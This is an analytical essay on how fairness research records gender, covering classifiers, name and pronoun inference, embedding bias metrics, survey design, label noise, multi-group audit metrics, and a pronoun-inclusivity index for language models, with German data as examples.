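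The best-known test of such software on trans people is from 2019. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker ran photographs with hashtags such as #woman and #transman through services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. Quaresmini and Zanotti report how often the services gave the right label:

| Hashtag | Average of the four services | Worst service |
|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4% |
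| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7% |

No service could correctly label people who tagged themselves as non-binary, agender or genderqueer. A 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru found error rates of up to 34.7% for dark-skinned women and up to 0.8% for light-skinned men. These figures are too old to describe current software, but even a more accurate classifier would still mislabel every non-binary person if its only labels were male and female.

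Quaresmini and Zanotti suggest letting people correct the software's output, as they would correct an acquaintance who got their gender wrong. This could work for a system that deals with its users directly, but it is little use in research on photographs collected from the web, because the people in them don't know that anyone has labelled them. Quaresmini and Zanotti also point out that some people reject gender categories altogether, so no label would be correct for them.

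Human labellers can at least decline to guess. In the study of German professors by Urchs and colleagues, a student assigned gender by hand from names and pictures on university websites, and was told to enter "unknown" unless highly certain. This reduces wrong labels, but a labeller can still be certain and wrong, most likely about trans people who have not changed their photograph or name.

### Pronouns and words

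Some studies infer a person's gender from the pronouns in a text about them, recording whichever of "he" and "she" the writer used more often. Urchs and colleagues did this with German newspapers. The method records referential gender, which depends on what the writer knew and how respectful the writer was. If a newspaper calls a trans woman "he", the study records her as a man. Devinney and colleagues consider pronouns one of the better proxies for gender in English, especially if a study includes more than "he" and "she", but stress that people who share a pronoun need not share a gender. The method counts a non-binary person who uses "she" as a woman and often leaves out one who uses "they", partly because software tends to treat "they" as a plural.

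Researchers also use texts as evidence of their author's gender. Larson describes a 2010 study in which Rao and colleagues found Twitter users of each gender through accounts linked to sororities, fraternities, and male and female hygiene products, then trained software to predict gender from the users' tweets. Larson calls this circular, since language supplied both the labels and the evidence for them. Larson also cites Bamman and colleagues' (2014) warning that studies which start from two categories become a "house of mirrors". Bamman's team also labelled Twitter users as men or women, by comparing their first names with census data, but grouped them by how they wrote, without regard to those labels. Some of the resulting patterns cut across gender. Larson thinks this study handled gender more cautiously than the others in the review.

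Word lists are a proxy for gender in the language itself, and researchers use them mainly to test software. One common method is to look at word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector), so that words from similar contexts have similar vectors. The gender of a word $w$ is then its closeness to the direction that leads from "she" to "he":

$$g(w)=\cos\big(\vec w,\ \vec{\text{he}}-\vec{\text{she}}\big)$$

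A positive score for "engineer" means that the word is nearer to "he" than to "she". The formula places every word on a line between "he" and "she", so a word that people associate with non-binary people can only fall between the two.

The lists usually contain pairs such as "king" and "queen", but some include body parts and diseases. Devinney and colleagues discuss a widely reused list of words that are supposedly gendered by definition, including "uterus", "penis" and "ovarian cancer". Another influential paper paired "she" and "ovarian cancer" with "he" and "prostate cancer", and rated the analogy as "gender appropriate". Several papers dismissed "he gave birth" as "nonsensical" or something similar, although some trans men do give birth. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* also criticises lists that tie pronouns to organs. Here the method misclassifies sentences rather than people. A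 researcher who uses these lists will count a language model as correct whether it gives "he gave birth" a low probability, which is statistically reasonable, or treats it as impossible.

Adding a third value does not always help. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* asked models to imagine the child who had written a given phrase, coded "girl" as 1, "boy" as 0 and "non-binary" as 0.5, and measured how far the average answer was from the stereotype. For a phrase about a doll, where the stereotype is 1, this index cannot distinguish ten "non-binary" answers from five "girl" and five "boy" answers, because both sets average 0.5. The coding also treats non-binary as halfway between boy and girl, which is not what the word means. The study had a better rule for trans characters, coding them by the gender identity the model gave them.

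### Two official records

Even official records can be wrong or ambiguous before a fairness researcher sees them. The German Credit dataset, a standard test case in fairness research, contains 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made in the 1970s. Researchers use it to check whether software that predicts repayment treats women and men equally. The dataset records sex only in a column called "personal status and sex", which combines sex with marital status. The documentation lists a code for single women, but no borrower has it.

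In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping compared the dataset with older German publications that used the same loans, and found that the documentation had the codes wrong:

| Code | Borrowers | Meaning in the documentation | Meaning according to Grömping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | divorced or separated man | divorced or separated man |
| 2 | 310 | divorced, separated or married woman | single man, or woman who is not single |
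| 3 | 548 | single man | married or widowed man |
| 4 | 92 | married or widowed man | single woman |

Under the old reading, the codes gave every borrower's sex, with 310 women and 690 men. AI Fairness 360, an IBM toolkit that many researchers use, built this reading into its code. Under Grömping's reading, the 598 borrowers with codes 1 and 3 are men and the 92 with code 4 are women, but code 2 includes both sexes. The column doesn't show which of the 310 borrowers with code 2 are women, so the total number of women could be anywhere from 92 to 402. A researcher who follows the old reading counts all 92 single women as men and an unknown number of single men as women.

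The German Credit case is a documentation error, and a correct codebook from the start would have prevented some of the damage. By contrast, most published tables in Germany's current official statistics deliberately have only two gender columns, although the civil register also allows "divers" and no entry. Where the numbers are small, the Federal Statistical Office protects confidentiality by randomly assigning people with "divers" or no entry to "female" or "male". It notes this in its tables on university students, for example.

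The reason is sound for detailed tables. If a table by subject, university and year showed a single student as "divers", classmates could identify that student and learn other facts from the same row. The risk is much smaller in national totals. The 2022 census counted about 1,000 people registered as "divers" and about 1,300 without an entry, in a population of almost 83 million.

Those 2,300 people are less than 0.003% of the population, so assigning them at random makes almost no difference to the totals for women and men. It also favours neither group, unlike a rule that counted them all as men. But the label is wrong for all of them, and a researcher who downloads the table can't tell which entries were assigned at random. The census figure is also a poor estimate of the number of non-binary people, because in 2022 the simple route to a "divers" entry still required a medical certificate.

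### Asking people

Larson proposes four guidelines for researchers who use gender as a variable. They should state which theory of gender they are using, use gender only if the research question requires it, explain how they assigned people to categories, and respect the difficulties people may have when asked to identify their gender. Devinney and colleagues argue that researchers should state their theory of gender in all work on gender bias, including studies with no human participants.

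The guideline on explaining how gender was assigned applies even when people chose their own category. Larson discusses several studies that took gender from blog or social media profiles, and none reported what options the site offered or how many users declined to answer. If the site offered only "male" and "female", some trans and non-binary users may have left the field blank or picked an answer that did not fit.

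A text box lets people describe their gender in their own words, so no option is missing. But researchers have to sort the answers into groups before they can compare them, and in doing so they may reintroduce the categories they wanted to avoid. Most surveys instead offer a list with a text box at the end.

The options on such lists can also cause problems. *Nonbinary Systems* (Strauss, Borges and colleagues, 2020), which argues that planetary science should collect gender only by voluntary self-identification, describes a staff survey at NASA's Goddard centre with the options "male", "female", "transgender male", "transgender female", "neither" and a text box. A trans man who regards himself simply as a man could correctly choose either "male" or "transgender male", but the results would separate him from other trans people in the first case and from other men in the second. Common Voice,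 a public collection of speech recordings, expanded its options from two to a list that includes "transgender" next to "female/feminine" and "male/masculine", which can cause the same problem.

One solution is to let people choose several answers. A feedback survey at a 2020 space science conference allowed this, and 13% of respondents chose "nonbinary", two thirds of whom also ticked something else. In larger surveys of the field, about 1% chose non-binary or a similar option. The difference probably has more to do with who attended the conference than with the form. The two-thirds figure is more useful, because those people would have had to leave out part of their answer on a form with one choice. Allowing several answers makes analysis harder, since the usual fairness metrics assume that groups do not overlap. Researchers have to decide whether someone who ticks "woman" and "nonbinary"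 belongs to one group, the other, both or a separate group.

The other solution is a two-step design, in which the survey asks for a person's sex assigned at birth and then for their current gender. Someone who answers "female" and "man" is a trans man, and nobody has to choose between "man" and "transgender". A 2022 report by the US National Academies recommended this approach. The design also gives researchers both variables, so a medical study can use sex assigned at birth and a study of harassment can use gender. Similarly, the recruitment website Prolific now lets people record their gender identity and whether they are trans, in addition to the sex on their documents.

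Two-step questions ask for sex assigned at birth, which some trans people do not want to disclose. Strauss and colleagues warn that in a small field, a few demographic answers can be enough to identify someone. The two questions may also fail to record that a person is intersex.

Self-reports contain errors too, and these can be serious for small groups. The 2021 census in England and Wales asked whether people's gender was the same as their sex registered at birth, and 0.5% answered that it was not. The share was higher among people with poor English, some of whom had probably misunderstood the question, and in 2024 the figures lost their status as accredited official statistics. Suppose a survey of a million people includes 5,000 who are trans, all of whom answer correctly. If 0.5% of the other 995,000 misread the question, 4,975 people are wrongly recorded as trans, about half of the recorded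 group. The same errors would barely affect the figures for women or men. For this reason, some two-step surveys ask people to confirm their answers when their sex registered at birth and current gender differ.

Some people do not want to state their gender. Weber and colleagues describe "critical refusal", which means declining to let institutions measure or label one's identity. Leaving a field blank can be a form of refusal. Researchers often delete incomplete rows, which removes people who refused along with those who forgot to answer. A separate option such as "prefer not to say" at least lets researchers report how many people refused.

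Asking speakers their gender is also the wrong method for some questions. A study of how listeners react to voices needs the gender that listeners hear. *Beyond the Binary* recommends that dataset creators disclose when a listener or a program assigned the gender, and call it perceptual gender. A recording can then have separate fields for the speaker's own answer and the listeners' judgement, and a difference between them is a finding rather than an error.

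### Predicting gender and imputing it

Researchers who infer gender usually do so because they have too many people to ask. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, from 2018, acknowledges that inferring gender from first names builds in the gender binary and that self-identification would be better, but calls inference unavoidable for large historical collections of publications. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities*, from 2026, also infers gender from names because of the scale, but acknowledges that this does not reveal people's gender identity.

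*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) tries to reconcile two views common among fairness researchers: that predicting people's gender is wrong, and that predicted gender can reveal discrimination. The paper separates legitimacy from validity (whether a measurement captures its concept). It defines a prediction as illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. If an oppressive state accurately classified people by gender in order to persecute them, its classification would be valid but illegitimate.

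By this test, every gender prediction is illegitimate to some degree, because it may misgender someone and because even a correct guess assumes that others can decide a person's gender. Predicting gender also reinforces the norms that link looks or names to gender, and the short list of labels in use. Dong and Wang call a prediction "imputation" if people use it only to audit or describe a system and draw conclusions about groups, not individuals. Imputation is no more legitimate than other predictions, but it can be valid.

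Their argument relies on a distinction by the writer Julia Serano. Traditional sexism is directed against women and femininity, and oppositional sexism against people who depart from gender norms, including trans people. Much traditional sexism depends on perceived gender, as when a man harasses a non-binary person in the street because he takes them for a woman. In such cases, recording perceived gender captures the relevant variable. It doesn't for oppositional sexism, because the harm often consists in a mismatch between a person's gender and the label imputed to them, and recording only that label conceals the mismatch.

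Adding up probabilities can also estimate the number of women and men in a group more accurately than labelling each person. Suppose a shortlist contains 100 people called Leslie, and the tool gives each a 77% chance of being a woman. Labelling each person by the more likely gender would count 100 women, while adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of 77 women and 23 men without assigning a gender to any individual. This works only if the tool's probabilities match the proportions among the people on the list, which statisticians call calibration. If only half of the Leslies in this profession are women, the estimate is about 27 women too high, and a longer shortlist will not correct the error. Dong and Wang therefore recommend checking estimates against self-reports where possible.

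They also require that the benefit be unavailable by other reasonable means, and a measurement that leads to no action may not count as a benefit. The concept has to be narrow, such as "perceived gender based on a résumé", and the data have to match it. For that concept, researchers could ask recruiters how they read each name instead of using baby names, which record sex assigned at birth. The inputs matter too. Dong and Wang cite a 2023 study in which software could predict gender from image features such as background colours even after the researchers had removed the person from the picture.

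Their case studies show how much the setting matters. Checking whether an image generator draws mostly male-looking doctors misgenders nobody, because the doctors do not exist and have only a perceived gender. Using face-recognition software to count women's screen time in films is harder to justify, because the actors are real and audiences also judge gender by voice and dialogue. Looking up the actors' biographies would probably be more accurate.

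Lockhart and colleagues reach similar conclusions. They advise researchers not to infer gender from names without a justification, to use the method when perceived gender is the topic, to adapt it to the population, and to prefer totals to individual labels. They also suggest using it only for groups for which it is accurate, but this would remove many Chinese women from a study of gender inequality, although they may be among those with the most to lose from discrimination.

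Keyes regards a trans-inclusive system that defines people's gender without their consent as "a contradiction in terms". Dong and Wang agree that such systems are harmful, but argue that the harm is sometimes worth accepting. Their best evidence comes from a case of imputing race. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau imputed borrowers' race from names and addresses to uncover disparities in car loans, and its opponents attacked the method as statistically invalid. Anyone who holds that imputation can never be valid has to agree with those opponents, even if the disparities were real.

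This seems right for discrimination by people who see only a name or a face. It is a weaker defence of current practice, because the popular name tools were not built from recruiters' perceptions, and Dong and Wang say that many existing applications fall short. Adding up probabilities also doesn't help non-binary people, because a tool that splits each name's probability between women and men will always estimate the number of non-binary applicants as zero.

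## What binary coding does to fairness metrics

If a name tool always puts the number of non-binary applicants at zero, any fairness metric that researchers calculate from its labels ignores those applicants too. Suppose 490 men, 490 women and 20 non-binary people apply for jobs at a firm, and its software recommends 147, 147 and 2 of them for interview. That is 30% of the men, 30% of the women and 10% of the non-binary applicants. An auditor who compares selection rates could code the 20 in at least four ways:

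| What the auditor does with the 20 | Men | Women | Non-binary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 147 of 490 (30.0%) | 147 of 490 (30.0%) | – | 0 |
| Counts ten as men and ten as women, with one selected in each ten | 148 of 500 (29.6%) | 148 of 500 (29.6%) | – | 0 |
| Counts all of them as women | 147 of 490 (30.0%) | 149 of 510 (29.2%) | – | 0.8 points |
| Counts them as a third group | 147 of 490 (30.0%) | 147 of 490 (30.0%) | 2 of 20 (10.0%) | 20 points |

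Only the last row shows that men and women were three times as likely as non-binary applicants to get an interview. The second row is roughly what the German statistical office does when it assigns people with a "divers" entry at random.

With two columns, the software would pass the audit however it treated the 20. With all 20 counted as women, the gap would be 1.2 points if the software rejected them all and 2.7 points if it selected them all. Both are under the 5-point limit used in the emergency-room audit *EQUITRIAGE*.

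Two selections among 20 non-binary applicants are very little evidence. The Wilson 95% confidence interval for their selection rate is about 3% to 30%, which just includes the 30% rate for men and women. If non-binary applicants really had a 30% chance, the software would still pick two or fewer of 20 about 3.5% of the time. This is a good reason to look further, but not proof of discrimination. If the same thing happened in ten rounds of hiring, the auditor would have 20 selected out of 200 and an interval of about 7% to 15%, clearly below 30%. The auditor can combine the rounds only if the firm's records keep the third value.

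### When some labels are wrong

A two-valued column has no correct label for the 20, but it can also hold wrong labels for men and women, for example because a researcher guessed from first names. Take equal numbers of men and women, of whom the software selects shares $p_m$ and $p_w$. A share $e$ of each group, picked at random, has the wrong label. The people recorded as men are then a mixture of $1-e$ men and $e$ women, and the reverse holds for the people recorded as women. The observed rates are

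$$\tilde p_m=(1-e)\,p_m+e\,p_w \qquad \tilde p_w=(1-e)\,p_w+e\,p_m$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\tilde p_m-\tilde p_w=(1-2e)(p_m-p_w)$$

Random errors in gender labels shrink the measured gap. If 5% of labels are wrong, a true gap of 10 points looks like 9. If 25% are wrong, it looks like 5, and at 50% it disappears, because the labels are no better than coin tosses.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove a version for groups of any size in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*. If $\alpha$ is the share of recorded men who are women, and $\beta$ is the share of recorded women who are men, the observed gap is $(1-\alpha-\beta)$ times the true gap. The same holds for the gap in true positive rates when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are calculated only among suitable applicants.

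Lockhart and colleagues found that genderize.io misclassified roughly 7% of women and 2% of men overall. With equal numbers of women and men, these rates make $\alpha$ 6.7% and $\beta$ 2.1%, so a 10-point gap would look like 9.1 points. For Chinese scholars the error rates were 43% and 13%. With equal numbers again, $\alpha$ is 33% and $\beta$ is 19%, and a 10-point gap would look like 4.8 points, just small enough to pass a 5-point test.

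An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them by dividing the observed gap by the factor or by setting a stricter limit on that gap. To keep the true gap between Chinese women and men below 5 points, the observed gap would have to stay below about 2.4. Lamy and colleagues also suggest adding errors on purpose to protect privacy. If a computer flips a random quarter of the labels, nobody can be sure of any one person's gender, but a researcher who knows the rate can double the observed gap to estimate the true one. This estimate is noisier, so it takes more data.

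In the invented survey of a million people, about half of those recorded as trans were cis people who had misread the question. That makes $\alpha$ about 0.5 and $\beta$ almost zero in the formula, so any measured gap between trans and cis people would be about half its true size.

All of this assumes that the errors have nothing to do with how the software treats people. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023), which uses the same factor for groups that a program has guessed, states this assumption. It can easily fail when the researcher and the software both rely on names. Suppose 1,000 men all have names that sound male, and so do 100 of 1,000 women. The software selects 30% of applicants with male-sounding names and 20% of the others. It selects 30% of the men and 21% of the women, so the true gap is 9 points. An auditor who codes gender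 by name finds 30% against 20%, a gap of 10. The formula predicts that the auditor's gap will be smaller than 9, so "correcting" the 10 would give 11, which is further from the true gap. The 10-point gap correctly measures the difference in how the software treats people it classifies as men and as women.

Correcting for errors does not help the 20 non-binary applicants either. The method in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) works with more than two groups. But such methods only estimate how people are really distributed over the values in the column, so they cannot recover a group for which the column has no value.

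### Comparing three or more groups

With three groups, the auditor has to turn several rates into one verdict. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, list the summaries that fairness papers and software use. For the 1,000 applicants, with selection rates of 30%, 30% and 10%, the main ones are:

| Summary | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Highest rate minus lowest rate | 20 points |
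| Highest rate divided by lowest rate | 3 |
| Largest distance from the mean of the three rates (23.3%) | 13.3 points |
| Average distance from that mean | 8.9 points |
| Variance of the three rates | 0.0133 |

Another approach is to report only the worst-off group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) uses worst-group accuracy, the share of correct predictions in the group for which the system works worst. The equivalent for selection rates would be the 10% rate for non-binary applicants.

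The choice can determine whether a small group noticeably affects the result. Some researchers multiply a group's distance from the average by its share of the population. The 20 applicants' selection rate is 19.6 percentage points below the overall rate of 29.6%, but they make up only 2% of all applicants. Their weighted gap is therefore 0.4 points, which is hardly better than dropping them.

Lum and colleagues show that all the summaries in the table are biased upwards, meaning that on average they exaggerate the differences between groups. Each group's observed rate differs a little from its true rate by chance. These chance differences spread the rates apart, and the summaries include that extra spread. The effect is largest when some groups are small.

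Suppose the software were fair and gave everyone a 30% chance. With 490 men and 490 women, the gap between them would still average about 2 points. Adding the 20 non-binary applicants as a third group would raise the average largest gap between any two groups to about 9 points. An auditor who adds a third gender will therefore tend to report more unfairness, even when the software is fair. This gives a firm that wants to pass an audit a reason to record only two genders.

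Lum and colleagues can calculate exactly how much the variance is exaggerated. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' sampling variances. For a selection rate $Y_k$ in a group of $n_k$ people, the estimated sampling variance is $Y_k(1-Y_k)/n_k$. In the example this is 0.0004 for both the men and the women and 0.0045 for the 20 non-binary applicants, so the mean is 0.0018. Subtracting this from the observed variance of 0.0133 gives an estimated true variance of 0.0115.

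The corrected figure is still an estimate, and calculating a reliable interval around it is difficult. A common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data and recalculates the figure each time. But the observed data already contain chance differences, and the resampling adds a second set. In a simulation with 5,000 people in 100 groups and no real differences between the groups, bootstrap intervals for the corrected variance never contained the true value, although they should have 95% of the time. After Lum's team subtracted both sets of chance differences, the intervals contained it more than 99% of the time.

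They also tried this on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark of income data from the 1994 US census. White people made up 86% of the test data, and the group labelled American Indian and Eskimo made up 0.9%. With the usual method, true positive rates appeared to differ clearly between racial groups and between age groups. With the double correction, the intervals for these differences included zero, so there might have been no difference.

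### Leaving small groups out

Many auditors avoid the problem by leaving out small groups. Tomar keeps only groups with at least 25 people in the test data. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) requires at least 100, and for error rates it also requires at least 30 people with a positive outcome and 30 with a negative one. Either rule would exclude the 20 non-binary applicants, and the gap would be zero again.

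The reason for such rules is sound, because a single decision can change a small group's result. If the software had picked one more of the 20 non-binary applicants, their selection rate would have been 15% instead of 10%. Zhang and Chu also apply the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The non-binary applicants' rate is 33% of the highest, which clearly fails. If the software had picked five of them instead of two, their rate would have been 83% of the highest, which passes.

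Tomar found similar instability in which group is worst off. Between two runs of the same audit that differed only in the random seed (which also changed the sampled data), the worst-off combination of race and sex differed in about 58% of the cases compared.

Even so, Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups may marginalise them further. One compromise is to leave the group out of the pass-or-fail verdict but print "2 of 20 non-binary applicants" next to it. This avoids claims the data can't support and lets someone else combine the count with other data. In a small firm, though, the count might reveal who the two are.

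A multi-group metric can also improve without helping the worst-off group. The software could reach a gap of zero by selecting 49 men, 49 women and 2 non-binary applicants, which is 10% of each group, but this would help none of the 20 non-binary applicants. Researchers call this levelling down, and it happens in practice. Tomar tested a standard method that adjusts the software's cut-offs until it satisfies equalised odds, and found that it lowered both overall and worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points.

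Smith and colleagues give three reasons for limiting their R package, fairmetrics, to two values. One is the lack of agreement about all this, for which they cite Lum's paper. The other two are that decisions such as hiring usually have two outcomes, and that group fairness is the most common framework for such decisions. Those two reasons explain why the outcome is limited to two values, but not why gender is.

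The remaining reason explains why the package does not offer a single number for three groups, but it is a weak reason to drop the third group. An auditor can run the package once to compare non-binary applicants with men and again to compare them with women, without needing an agreed way to summarize the two results. Unlike much fairness software, fairmetrics also gives a confidence interval for each gap, which is especially useful for a group of only 20. The auditor would still have to allow for the greater chance of a false alarm when making more comparisons.

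### Gender as a line from "she" to "he"

In a table of applicants, the auditor can at least add a third value. Some tests of language software have two genders built into the calculation. The best-known example is the score that places each word in an embedding on a line from "she" to "he". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) introduced it after finding that a single direction largely captures gender. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) gives the resulting metric, called direct bias, for a set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral:

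$$DB(N)=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\left|\cos(\vec w,\vec g)\right|$$

Here $\vec g$ is the direction from "she" to "he", and the cosine is zero for a word that leans toward neither. If every word is like this, the metric is zero and researchers describe the embedding as free of direct bias.

A word can lean toward neither "she" nor "he" for very different reasons. Suppose an embedding has only three numbers per word. The first runs from "she" to "he", the second is high for furniture, and the third is high for words about non-binary people. "Table" is (0, 1, 0) and "non-binary" is (0, 0, 1). Both have a cosine of zero with the gender direction, so the metric scores "non-binary" as neutral, just like "table". A job title at (0, 0.6, 0.8) would also score zero, despite its strong association with non-binary people. In a real embedding no single number has such a clear meaning, but the geometry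 is the same.

A single line cannot represent three genders that are equally different from one another, because three equally spaced points form a triangle. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018) describes a method with the same limit, since it stores gender in a single number at the end of each word's vector. The paper leaves genders beyond the binary to future work.

Embeddings do contain associations that this metric misses. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) reports that the nearest neighbours of words for non-binary people were derogatory, and that these words had more negative associations than words for women and men. It found no clear link to typically male or typically female jobs. "Nonbinary" was slightly closer to "nurse" (0.129) than to "doctor" (0.037) and furthest from "engineer" (−0.243). Most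 researchers checked only for job stereotypes, so they would have missed the derogatory associations. The paper also notes that these words are extremely rare in the texts software learns from, so their positions are unreliable, much like a selection rate based on 20 people.

A score of zero is not even good evidence that women and men are treated equally. The 2016 paper also proposed removing bias by setting the gender score of neutral words to zero. *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) showed that this mostly hides the bias. Afterwards, "nurse" is no longer close to explicitly female words, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so a program can still identify which jobs are stereotypically female.

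### Swapping words

The other common method is to swap gendered words and compare the results, as in the résumé experiments that change only the applicant's name. This does not strictly require two genders, and Gerszberg and colleagues used three sets of pronouns. But it needs words that differ only in gender, and these are hard to find even for two genders. Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, borrows an example from Devinney and colleagues, "bachelor" and "spinster", which look like a pair although "spinster" is an insult and "bachelor" can also refer to a degree. A matching word for a third gender is even harder to find. "Parent" can replace "mother", but it is also the normal word for mothers and fathers together, so a reader has no reason to think of a non-binary parent.

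Calado, who draws on queer studies, argues that fairness researchers think of bias, as well as gender, in binary terms, and that this leads to two myths. The first is that bias is categorical, so a single score can show whether it is present. The second is that bias is zero-sum, so making "he" and "she" symmetrical removes it. Calado instead distinguishes three kinds of bias, which are denigration (such as slurs), stereotypes and underrepresentation. One can turn into another. For example, Calado cites a study in which names that were rare in the training text got more negative scores than common ones, so rarity alone made the groups concerned look worse.

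The first criticism is a little overstated, since the usual embedding tests give a continuous score, not a yes or no. But Calado is right that a single number mixes different harms together, and the 1,000 applicants illustrate both myths. The gap between men and women is zero and their rates are symmetrical, yet the audit leaves out 20 people, which is underrepresentation, and the software may also be rejecting them unfairly.

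Calado's remedy is less convincing. Calado suggests mixing stereotypes rather than removing them, for example by adding phrases like "the pretty doctor" to the training data, which pair a feminine adjective with a job people associate with men. This may loosen the link between gender and jobs, but it still uses only masculine and feminine stereotypes. Calado acknowledges that the paper does not explicitly consider non-binary identities.

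Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the more basic objection that nobody can switch a person's sex and hold everything else fixed. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the difference vanished within departments. The overall gap arose because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as a diagram with one arrow from gender to admission, which stands for discrimination, and another path through the choice of department. To measure discrimination, one imagines everyone applying to the same department and then changes only the applicant's sex.

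This works only if each arrow is a separate mechanism that one could change without affecting the others, an assumption called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject it for sex. They argue that many of the supposed effects of sex, such as which subjects people expect women to study, are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society. In their view, removing these effects would leave only a bodily feature, without the social meaning that makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. They rename the "Gender" box in Pearl's diagram "Sex" because the diagram treats it as a bodily trait.

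The objection also applies to the usual reading of résumé experiments. If a researcher changes "Emily" to "Greg" on a nursery teacher's résumé, the reader sees a man in a job that few men do, so more than the teacher's sex has changed. A non-binary version is even less equivalent, because writing "they/them" after a name reveals that the applicant is probably non-binary and is willing to tell an employer so, while "he/him" after a man's name reveals much less.

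This seems right as an argument about people, but it is weaker against tests of software, because a researcher can change the name on a résumé and leave the rest alone. Such a test soundly measures how the software reacts to the name on that résumé. It would be wrong to call the result the effect of sex, or to assume that it would be the same on a different résumé. The objection also doesn't remove the need to count, since an auditor can still compare 2 of 20 with 147 of 490, whatever makes someone non-binary.

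### An index with eleven pronouns

The *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* tries to replace two-valued tests with a broader one. It covers 11 sets of English pronouns: "he", "she", singular "they" and eight neopronouns, including "xe", "ze" and "thon". Its seven parts examine whether a language model

- continues a text with the pronoun that the text uses;
- writes equally positive text for every pronoun;
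- writes equally inoffensive text for every pronoun;
- gives similar answers when only the pronoun changes;
- avoids linking hobbies, colours and character traits to a gender;
- avoids linking jobs to a gender;
- solves mathematical problems equally well whichever pronoun they contain.

Each part gives a score from 0 to 1, and the index is the average of these scores times 100. Of the 22 models in the study, GPT-4o scored highest, at 73, and Vicuna lowest, at 49. All the models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current models.

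As in the résumé experiment with three sets of pronouns, every group gets the same number of prompts (200 per pronoun in the first part), so none is too small. The index also shows errors that a test with only "he" and "she" would miss. Most of the large models continued "he" and "she" correctly more than 90% of the time, but even the best rarely reached 50% for neopronouns, and they often used "he" or "she" instead. When a prompt called someone named Sophia "best known for his book", Claude 4 wrote "her", which would misgender a man or a non-binary person named Sophia who uses "he".

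The scores themselves are less reliable than these findings. The first and last parts use the formula

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the model's average accuracy over the 11 pronouns and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the accuracy varies between them. A model that is right 5% of the time for every pronoun has $\sigma=0$ and gets a perfect 1. A model that is always right for "he", "she" and "they" and right 60% of the time for the neopronouns gets only 0.80, although it is far better for everyone. Something like this happened in the mathematics part, where LLaMA 2 solved about 14% of the problems and still scored 0.81. GPT-4o solved 80% and scored 0.96. The paper's appendix acknowledges that a model can be consistent by being uniformly wrong.

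The parts on jobs and stereotypes have a different weakness. The model continues sentences such as "My friend is a doctor" several times, and the score depends on how evenly it uses all the sets of pronouns except singular "they", which is excluded because models use it so often that it would skew the results. Yet "they" is the obvious choice for a friend whose gender nobody has mentioned. To get a perfect score, a model would have to use "thon" as often as "she", which hardly any English speaker does. No model produced a neopronoun unprompted, so in practice these parts mostly measure the balance between "he" and "she".

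The scores do not measure that balance well either. The formula gives about 0.1 to a model that calls every nurse "she" and every builder "he", and also to a model that calls everyone "she", though only the first follows the stereotype. The paper also contradicts itself about what the scores mean. The main text presents Phi-3's 0.72 on stereotypes as a sign of fairness, but the appendix lists it among the highest levels of stereotyping.

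Averaging the index's seven parts also hides differences between models. Claude 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro both have an index of 67, but Claude 4 scored 0.80 for using the right pronoun and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 0.55. Someone who uses "xe" would care much more about that difference than about the index. The study also reports the accuracy for each pronoun, which is more useful than the index.

The index also compares pronouns, not identities, and covers only English. It cannot replace an audit of real decisions. It could show that a language model writes less favourably about someone called "they", which might explain why the firm's software rejected 18 of its 20 non-binary applicants, but only the firm's own records can show that those rejections happened.

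## What German grammar prevents in empirical research

The Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index covers eleven sets of pronouns, all of them English. Researchers who work on German often give the language as a reason for recording only two genders, but this can refer to four different limits. The first is grammar, which may force a choice between masculine and feminine or use one form for two meanings. The second is usage, when a neutral form exists but hardly anybody uses it. The third is tools, when writers use the form but software fails to recognise it. The fourth is data, when the texts and records don't contain the information. Researchers can't change German grammar or what journalists write, but they can correct a program or ask people for the missing information.

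Urchs and colleagues published three studies in 2025 that define gender as social and record two values, each time for a different reason:

| Study | Material | Evidence of gender | Stated reason for two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| *taz2024full* | 1.8 million newspaper articles, 1980–2024 | pronouns | German has no widely used non-binary pronouns |
| *Fair Play in the Newsroom* | the same articles | pronouns | the articles represent non-binary people too little |
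| *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* | web presence of 1,382 professors | names and pictures | public profiles show little else |

### People without a pronoun

The articles come from the website of *taz*, a left-leaning Berlin newspaper. Urchs and colleagues used software that first finds the names of people in an article and merges variants, such as a full name and a surname. A second program matches each pronoun to a person, and whichever of "sie" (she) and "er" (he) is more common for that person determines their recorded gender.

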